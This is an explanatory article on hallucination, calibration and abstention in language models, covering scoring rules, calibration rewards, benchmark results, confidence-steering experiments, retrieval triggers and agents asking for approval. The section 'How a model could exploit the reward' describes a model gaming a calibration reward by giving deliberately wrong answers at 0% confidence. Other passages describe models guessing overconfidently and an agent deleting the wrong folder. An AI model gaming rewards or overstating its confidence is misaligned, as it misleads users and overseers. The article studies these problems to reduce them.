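| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
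| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Unanswered | 52% | 1% |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Score if an error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if an error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, both models would score lower than a program that answers nothing.

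The negative scores are a little unfair, because the models weren't told that errors would lose points and so couldn't adjust for the penalty. Gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, which is a sensible record if the penalty is small but a poor one if it is large.

### Putting the penalty in the question

An open rubric solves this problem by stating the scoring rule along with the question. A right answer earns 1 point, and the rule can either deduct L points for an error or give t points for an abstention. By the threshold rule for abstaining, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L) in the first case and above t in the second, so the two forms are equivalent if t = L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to credits of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

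The two rules give equivalent scores as well as the same threshold. Adding L to every score under the penalty rule and dividing by 1 + L turns 1, 0 and −L into 1, t and 0. The rules therefore always rank models in the same order, and a test designer can choose whichever is easier to explain. "Leave it blank for three-quarters of a point" may be clearer than "lose three points if you are wrong".

With an open rubric, accuracy and caution no longer conflict. The same model can guess at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and abstain from most of the same questions at t = 0.9. But the rubric supplies only the threshold, so the model still has to estimate its own chance of being right.

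*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers should change the scoring of the tests they already compete on instead of adding new tests for hallucination. If hundreds of well-known tests reward guessing and a handful penalise it, a cautious model will still look worse overall.

### Is scoring really to blame?

In its announcement, OpenAI argues that developers build and compare models with test scores in mind, which favours versions that guess. A test score doesn't itself alter a model's weights, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment in which developers trained the same model under two scoring rules and compared the results.

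Another possible explanation is that models learn to guess confidently from the way their answers are rated in training. Human raters tend to mark down expressions of doubt, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour answers with high confidence scores. Either bias could have this effect even if every public test penalised errors. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, and changing how tests are scored would not change the raters' preferences.

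Learning more will not by itself stop models from hallucinating, because no model can be right every time. According to the announcement, some questions have no answer that anyone can find, however large the model and however well it searches. For example, many people in history, unlike Kalai, have no birthday on record.

DeepSeek-V3 guessed even though its instructions told it to answer only if it knew, which is harder to reconcile with the incentive account. If models guessed only because a test rewarded it, this instruction should have stopped them. The result still fits the account if guessing is a habit from training that one sentence in a prompt doesn't undo. In that case, open rubrics will reduce hallucinations only if developers also train models on them.

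### Why honesty is the best report

Abstaining is a crude way to express doubt, because it only separates the questions a model answers from those it doesn't. A model can instead answer every question and state its confidence, provided the scoring gives it no reason to exaggerate. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, meet this condition.

Suppose that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports 60%, its expected Brier loss is

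0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If it reports 90%, the expected loss is

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

In general, reporting q when the true chance is p gives an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term depends only on how uncertain the answer is, so it is the same for any q. The second term is the extra loss from misreporting, in this case 0.3² = 0.09.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward overconfidence. Suppose the loss were the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), instead of the squared difference. For an event with a 60% chance of happening, a report of 60% would have an average loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a report of 100% would have an average loss of only 0.40. Training with this rule would teach a model to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

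### Training with a calibration reward

Many developers now train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, exactly like an accuracy test. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. Their model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

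R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

Even with the second term, the model earns the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If an answer's chance of being right is p, the best report is q = p, which gives an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², and this grows with p. With accurate reports, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Reporting 90% for the first answer lowers its average reward to 0.27.

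The reward is closely related to open rubrics. Suppose the credit for abstaining is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and software submits the answer only when q exceeds that value. The average score is then qa + (1 − q²)/2, which equals (1 + R)/2. Training on this reward is therefore equivalent to training on all these credit values at once.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

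| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, plus a second model that rates confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

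With the ordinary reward, the model's ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is no better than chance, as they would be if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA it was still better calibrated than the base model, because its accuracy rose. On the other sets, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse. A reward that ignores confidence thus produced a model that was always sure, which is the kind of direct evidence that the argument about tests lacks.

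The calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point. Much of its benefit there came from correcting the overall level of confidence. A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.235, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary reward and 0.21 for the calibration reward. The average token probability of the ordinary model's answers separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the calibration-trained model's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72, although its ECE was 0.36. On the unfamiliar datasets, the calibration reward had a clearer advantage, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for token probability.

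Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the written analysis.

The results in mathematics were less impressive. The calibration reward cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. The researchers could match that AUROC by first training the model on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step.

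### How a model could exploit the reward

A reward for calibration alone would be easy to exploit. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and incur no loss. Damani and colleagues warn that models, particularly larger ones, could do this under earlier methods, which used a scoring rule without rewarding correct answers.

Adding a point for a right answer closes the loophole only with some scoring rules. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. With log loss, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The wrong answer would score higher whenever the honest one had less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the Brier score, an honest answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average,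 which is never below zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the method as a drop-in replacement for the ordinary reward and attributes the exploit's failure to the upper limit on the Brier penalty.

Other weaknesses remain. The proof assumes that the grader is correct, but the grader for HotpotQA accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. A model trained this way learns the chance that its wording will match, which may be lower than the chance that it is right. The model can also earn a fair reward by always stating its average success rate on the training questions. This would fail on a new subject with a different success rate, and an ECE of 0.21 on the other sets is still high. Damani and colleagues also found that on unfamiliar questions the model's confidence in contradictory answers could add up to more than 100%.

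The method needs questions with known answers, and the experiments used one fairly small model. The trained model always answers, so a user or a program still has to decide which percentages are too low to act on.

### What changed in 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that penalises errors. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources. The models can't search the web. Their instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. The score is

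100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so the best confidence threshold for answering is 50%. The instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, don't state this threshold, so the rubric is only partly explicit. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will score lower because it abstains too often.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth. The table shows how some of the leading models have done since. It combines the launch results with later ones from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, and includes results for the revised version from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong and other answers are approximate figures derived from the published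 scores.

| Date | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Autumn 2026, revised | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Autumn 2026, revised | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

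The best score on the original questions rose from 5 to 44 in ten months, with GPT-6 Astra just ahead of Fable 5.1 by September. The revised version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

Much of the rise came from more right answers. Their share went up by 28 percentage points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.1, which left fewer questions to get wrong. Fable 5.1 still usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers but declined most of the questions it would have missed. Fable 5.1 would lead by about 9 points on an accuracy test, but Carbon leads by 8 on AA-Omniscience. If each error subtracted 3 points and neither model changed its answers, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Carbon about 45.

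The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, not among all the questions. GPT-5's rate at launch was 81%, although it answered 49% of all the questions wrongly. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that Google model. On the revised version of the test, another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. The models and the questions both differ, but a gap this large suggests that developers can train a model to abstain far more often than was usual in 2025.

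However, a low rate doesn't make a model useful, because a model can achieve one by declining nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%. Argon also gave up some answers to reach its 4%. Its score was not among the top three, which means it got fewer than half of the questions right.

Abstention now counts on a general scoreboard too, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* had urged. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the company's main index of model ability, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This combination has an odd effect on the threshold. If A is a model's accuracy and H its hallucination rate, answering one more question raises its index only when the chance of being right is above

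1 / (2(1 − A) + 1 − H)

For a model with a hallucination rate of 25%, the confidence threshold for answering is 43% if it gets a fifth of the questions right and 65% if it gets three-fifths right. The index therefore requires more caution from models that know more. It still gives most of its weight to tests that offer no credit for abstaining. The rising scores also don't show that the new incentives caused the improvement, because developers were making their models more knowledgeable and had their own reasons to reduce false answers.

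<!-- Note to the editor, not for print: the SimpleQA experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 is left out. Its results are only in the Nature article, which the researcher was refused with an order not to look for it elsewhere, so I used neither the copy (S4) nor the supplement (S9). The account of Kalai and colleagues rests on the 2025 preprint and OpenAI's announcement. No 2026 system cards were supplied, so their figures are missing too. -->

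## Whether language models act on their own confidence

Scoring rules that reward abstention can help only if a model's uncertainty affects what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by giving models a version of the safe option that neuroscientists offer to monkeys.

### The same questions with a way out

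Researchers at Google DeepMind turned the short factual questions of SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with one right answer and three wrong ones. For example, the options for who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first phase, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to choose one of the four options and got 63.7% of 1,000 questions right.

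The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence in two ways. They recorded the probability it gave to the option it chose and corrected the scale by temperature scaling on 1,000 other questions, which produced what they call calibrated confidence. To measure verbal confidence, they showed GPT-4o its own answer in a separate prompt and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

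The second phase repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, so 69.1% of its answers were right. An extra 10 percentage points of calibrated confidence in the first phase lowered its chance of abstaining on a question by about 12 points. The researchers measured this confidence before they offered the option to abstain, so the option can't have influenced the measurement.

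A model might also abstain because a question sounds hard or concerns an obscure subject. The researchers therefore tested several other predictors, including how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, how well Wikipedia covered it, and the question's topic and wording. Calibrated confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these.

According to the fitted curve, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. On this curve, the abstention rate falls gradually as confidence rises, from about 73% at 57% confidence to about 27% at 97%. The 77% midpoint depends on the statistical model, because the coefficients that the researchers published for confidence alone give a midpoint of 56%.

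Three other models also abstained more when their confidence was low, but their overall caution varied widely. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Right among the answers it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
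| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

The researchers also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. So few abstentions leave little to analyse, but excluding the model means the conclusion applies only to models that already abstained more often.

### Why accuracy rose so little

GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only about 5 percentage points higher. This is surprising because the main text reports that its calibrated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence on right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, about 94% of its answers should be right when it answers only the 43.4% of questions on which it is most confident.

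The AUROC of 0.90 comes from the questions used for calibration. On the 1,000 test questions it was 0.746, according to the supplement, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With the lower figure, the same calculation predicts an accuracy of about 82%, which accounts for roughly half of the shortfall.

The other half arises because GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence only loosely. The regression that predicts abstention from calibrated confidence has a pseudo-R² of 0.106. This means that using confidence lowers the average log loss by 10.6%, from 0.684 to 0.612, compared with predicting a 56.6% chance of abstention for every question. The typical probability given to what GPT-4o actually did rises only from 50% to 54%. Pseudo-R² tends to be lower than the ordinary share of variance explained, but most of the variation in abstention clearly had other causes. Confidence was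 the best predictor tested, and adding all the others raised the pseudo-R² only to 0.139.

If GPT-4o would otherwise have given the same answers as in the first phase, it withheld 337 right answers and 229 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good. The counts are approximate, because in 18% of cases the option it had chosen in the first phase was no longer its top choice among the four.

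The wording of the prompt may have weakened the link between GPT-4o's confidence and its decisions to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o may therefore have abstained on some questions because of the warning, not because it had low confidence in its best option. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models handle "none of the above" options badly, and these also require judging whether any of the other options is correct.

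### Adding confidence to Gemma

In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention using Google's Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could change. They chose 25 questions on which Gemma had been much more confident in an answer than in abstaining (64% versus 12% on average) and 25 on which it had been only slightly more confident (29% versus 27%). Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the groups did not differ in accuracy.

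The researchers subtracted the average activity of the second group from that of the first to get a steering vector for high confidence, and used its opposite for low confidence. They added these vectors at different strengths while Gemma read 500 other questions. The added activity was at most 6% as large as the activity already there, far less than in the experiments that steered Gemma with signals for known and unknown names.

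Steering had a large effect on abstention, which was about 28% without it. Averaged over layers 30 to 40 of the network, abstention rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

The vector could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing how much confidence it required. To separate these routes, the researchers used a mediation analysis. It estimates how much steering changes an intermediate quantity, multiplies this by the quantity's own effect on the outcome, and compares the product with the total effect:

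share through confidence = (effect of steering on confidence × effect of confidence on abstention) / total effect

The product was −0.55 and the total effect −0.82, both on the scale that logistic regression uses, which gives 67%. Another 26% went through a change in the level of confidence required. (The parts of such an analysis don't add up exactly to the total when the outcome is a yes-or-no choice.)

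### How strong is the causal evidence?

The experiment shows that a small change in Gemma's activity controls how often it abstains. It is less clear that this was a change in confidence. The researchers built the vector from the gap between Gemma's preference for answering and its preference for abstaining, so the vector may contain a simple tendency to choose option 5 along with any estimate of being right. The experimenters who stimulated monkeys' visual cortex avoided this problem because they selected neurons by the direction of motion they responded to most, not by any link with the safe option.

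The mediation analysis has a similar weakness. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when option 5 had a higher probability than each of the four answers. The analysis measured the shift in confidence as the change in the difference between these probabilities. The 67% therefore adds little to the basic result, because almost anything that made Gemma abstain less would appear to work through confidence, even a vector that only made it avoid the number 5.

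Gemma's accuracy also changed less than one might expect. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, it answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If steering had simply raised or lowered the confidence Gemma already had, the third it still answered in the low-confidence case should have been the questions it was most likely to get right. By the bell-curve calculation, it would have got about two-thirds of them right.

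A cleaner test would use a vector taken from the first phase, when the model had no option to abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, came close to this with the newer Gemma 4. He derived a direction related to verbal confidence from the network's activity just after it answered, before any mention of abstention. Steering along that direction changed how often the model later abstained. This makes it more likely that abstention depends on something already present when the model answers, and not just on a reaction to the extra option.

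### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the researchers changed the rule for when to answer, without altering the network. They told the models to rate their confidence silently from 0 to 100 and to answer only if it was above a given threshold. Otherwise, the models were to output 5, which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

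All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. The threshold and calibrated confidence both helped to predict whether a model would abstain. For GPT-4o, adding confidence to a regression that used only the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

The models followed the rule imprecisely. The table shows how each model would treat a question on which its calibrated confidence was 80%. The first column of figures gives the threshold at which the model would abstain half the time, and the other two are calculated from the published fits.

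| Model | Abstains half of the time at a threshold of | Abstains at a threshold of 0% | Abstains at a threshold of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect use of the rule | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 13% | 65% |
| Qwen 80B | 67% | 9% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 18% | 85% |

DeepSeek had nearly the right midpoint but responded weakly to changes in the threshold. Gemma responded most strongly but abstained too early. GPT-4o was even more cautious, and raising the threshold by 10 points made the answers it gave only about 1 percentage point more accurate. Some of this imprecision may come from the measurement, because the models had no access to the calibrated figures and may have followed the rule more closely by their own estimates.

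Gemma's result also depended on the wording of the prompt. With the instructions given to the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. The experiment shows that Gemma can follow a threshold, but a developer who uses an untested prompt may find that the model doesn't follow the threshold.

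### A poor guide to accuracy that predicts abstention

In all four models, verbal confidence predicted accuracy less well than calibrated confidence did. For GPT-4o, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance, while calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.746. But GPT-4o's verbal confidence improved predictions of when the model would abstain, even when the regression already included calibrated confidence and the question's difficulty. In the second phase, adding verbal confidence raised the regression's pseudo-R² for GPT-4o from 0.153 to 0.215.

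Kumaran and colleagues suggest that abstention depends on both the strength of the evidence for an answer, which appears in the option probabilities, and a separate evaluation of that answer, which the model can put into words. To look for a common source, they trained probes on Gemma's activity just before it answered. The probes could predict both kinds of confidence, and each kind contained information that the other lacked. But the probes predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the information about accuracy that they extracted didn't help predict abstention once both kinds of confidence were known. So Gemma didn't seem to use hidden knowledge of its errors when abstaining.

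A second signal can influence behaviour without being another estimate of whether an answer is correct. For example, a student's comfort with a topic may lead her both to say she is sure of an answer and to hand it in, even if comfort has little to do with whether she is right. Her stated confidence would then predict whether she hands in the answer better than it predicts her mark.

Kumaran tested this idea in the follow-up. Models answered a question and rated their confidence. Later, they saw the answer again and chose between showing it to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models that did not reason before answering, verbal confidence predicted the choice to show the answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. For calibrated probabilities, the difference was typically only 0.02. After he removed the part of verbal confidence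 that overlapped with those probabilities, the rest still predicted the model's choice but barely predicted accuracy. In four reasoning models, verbal confidence also predicted the choice better than it predicted accuracy.

He concludes that verbal confidence mainly expresses how ready the model is to commit to an answer. Part of the match may come from the task, since rating an answer and deciding whether to show it both require the model to judge something it has already written. This similarity can't explain the earlier result, where the models had to answer the question from scratch. If his interpretation is right, a user who reads "90% sure" learns mostly that the model would commit to its answer.

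### When errors become expensive

A model that uses its confidence well should also become more cautious when errors are penalized more heavily. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* by offering 1 point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and varying the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 only if it is at least 99% sure.

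The ten models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, hardly changed their behaviour as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they kept answering almost everything. When the penalty was 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its choice of whether to answer was consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of the questions. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

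Wang and colleagues then used a simple program that withheld a model's answer if its stated confidence was below the threshold for that penalty. After scaling for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and the other nine models also improved. But all ten still scored below zero, which is what a model would have scored by abstaining on every question. The stated confidence was far too high for such difficult questions, so the program let many wrong answers through.

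These results seem to conflict with those of the fourth phase, where models did respond to the threshold, but the instructions were different. Kumaran and colleagues stated the required confidence as a percentage, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the percentage. The questions and most of the models also differed. Together, the two studies suggest that confidence can influence whether a model abstains, but that models may fail to adjust to the stakes unless someone translates the stakes into a confidence threshold.

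Outside software can apply such a threshold, so the model doesn't have to follow it. By the earlier estimate, GPT-4o would have got about 82% right if a program had let it answer only the 434 questions it was most confident about. It got 69.1% right when it chose which questions to answer. Many systems that appear to act on a model's doubts work this way, with one program producing the text and another reading the probabilities.

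### Searching when a word is in doubt

A system that can search for documents has a better option than abstaining. An early method, FLARE, introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2023), uses token probabilities to decide when to search:

1. The language model writes a draft of its next sentence.
2. Software checks the probability of each token in the draft.
3. If they are all above a threshold, the sentence stays.
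4. If any is below it, the software uses the draft as a search query, usually without the doubtful words, and the model writes the sentence again with the documents it found.

Suppose a model is writing about a little-known painter and drafts "She was born in Lyon in 1871" but assigns low probabilities to "Lyon" and "1871". The software searches for her name and "She was born in", and the model can then take the place and date from a document. The query comes from a draft, so it concerns what the model is about to write. In the experiments, the software ran a search for 30% to 60% of sentences, depending on the task.

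In this version of FLARE, the software rather than the model triggers a search. The software has to treat a low probability as a sign of missing knowledge, which can be a mistake. The probability also drops when either "film" or "movie" would fit, and that doesn't justify a search.

In another version of FLARE, the model itself decides when to search and writes the query. The software only recognises the query, fetches the documents and removes the query from the text. This lets the model use whatever internal signs of doubt it has, but too many queries can interrupt the answer and make it worse. Self-RAG (2024) trains the model to decide when to search. According to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the model learns to produce special markers that request a search or judge whether the documents support what it has written.

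Every method that acts only when the model's confidence is low misses the errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 99% but the painter was born in Dijon, FLARE keeps the sentence unchanged. The model then predicts the next sentence from text that includes the false birthplace, so it may go on to describe her childhood in Lyon with equal confidence.

One way around this is to search before the model starts to write. *Evolve* (2026), a method for small language models, does this and then has the model write its whole answer from the retrieved documents. Overconfidence can't prevent the search, but the system also searches when the model could have answered correctly without one. The documents help only if the model follows them where they contradict what it learned in training.

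### Stopping weak lines of reasoning

Confidence can also determine how much computation a problem receives. A common way to improve a model's answers in mathematics is to have it solve the same problem many times and take a majority vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) introduced DeepConf, which discards or gives less weight to attempts that contain low-confidence passages. It can also stop such an attempt early to save computation.

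DeepConf measures confidence at each token from the k most likely candidates for the next one. If their probabilities are p₁ to p_k, then

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ ln p_j

Token confidence is higher when the model is more certain of the next token. When one candidate has almost all the probability, the others have very little, so their logarithms are large and negative, and the minus sign makes the result large and positive. For example, token confidence is 2.31 for two candidates with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, and 0.80 for two with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. The software averages token confidence over a moving window of tokens and can score each attempt by its least confident window.

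Suppose three attempts at a problem give the answer 38 and two give 42. A majority vote selects 38. If each attempt that gave 38 has a weight of 1 and each that gave 42 has a weight of 2, 42 wins the weighted vote by 4 to 3.

On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got 91.8% right with a single attempt per problem and 97.0% with a majority vote over 512 attempts. With DeepConf and the same 512 attempts, it got 99.9%. The gain over ordinary voting is less than one problem out of 30, because voting left little room for improvement. These results come from the version of DeepConf that finishes every attempt before choosing among them, which improves accuracy but doesn't save computation.

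The score may partly reflect an attempt's length rather than the model's confidence. A longer attempt contains more windows, so one of them is more likely to have a low average, even if the model is equally sure throughout. Since models often write more when a problem is hard for them, short attempts could be both more accurate and higher-scoring. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examines this possibility. The size of the window matters too. The original method used 2,048 tokens, while *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reduced it to 64 for problems that need less reasoning.

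DeepConf is also software outside the model. While writing an attempt, the model gets no information about that attempt's score or about other attempts. A reasoning model that writes "wait, let me check" and goes back a step may be using a signal of its own, but Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether confidence triggers such checks, because their models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

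Confident errors do more harm here than in a simple majority vote. If most attempts proceed smoothly from the same false assumption, their high confidence gives the wrong answer extra weight. An attempt in which the model detects the false assumption and becomes less confident may get a low score, and the software may stop it just before it reaches the right answer.

### Asking before acting

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or placing orders. An agent can ask a person before it acts. Whether it should depends on the costs as well as on its confidence. If p is the chance that the action is right, a mistake costs D and an interruption costs a, and the person would give the right answer, then asking is worthwhile when

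(1 − p) × D > a

If an agent loses 1,000 points for deleting the wrong folder and 5 points for asking a question, it should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure it has the right folder. A mistake in renaming a file might lose it only 10 points, so it should rename the file without asking if it is more than 50% sure.

The closest experiments use quiz questions. In the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study, choosing option 5 counted as asking for help, though the model received none. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the rule required it always to ask, it would still have answered about 15% of the time. That may be tolerable in a quiz, but not for an agent whose threshold for asking is 99%.

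*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a "Delegate Game", in which a model can hand a question over instead of answering it. The design discourages the model from judging a question by how hard it looks. After the analysis accounted for such surface cues, the decision to delegate followed the spread of the model's answer probabilities more closely than its stated confidence did, for most of the models tested. A model's decision to delegate may therefore reveal more about its uncertainty than its stated confidence does. This fits poorly with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence and later choices are closely related, though the games and the models were different.

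Neither experiment involved an agent about to take an action that is hard to undo, and an agent's uncertainty often has a different source. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that should refer a case to a doctor when the evidence conflicts or important patient information is missing. A model may recall medical facts perfectly and still not know which other drugs the patient takes. Confidence measured on quiz questions gives little indication of whether the model would notice such a gap.

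An agent that relies on its own confidence asks for approval only when that confidence is low. If it is confident but wrong about which of two folders is the old one, it deletes the wrong one without asking. Software that reads the agent's token probabilities would make the same mistake, because those probabilities would be high too. A rule that every deletion needs approval doesn't depend on confidence, but it interrupts the user each time and prevents the mistake only if the user checks the folder's name before agreeing.
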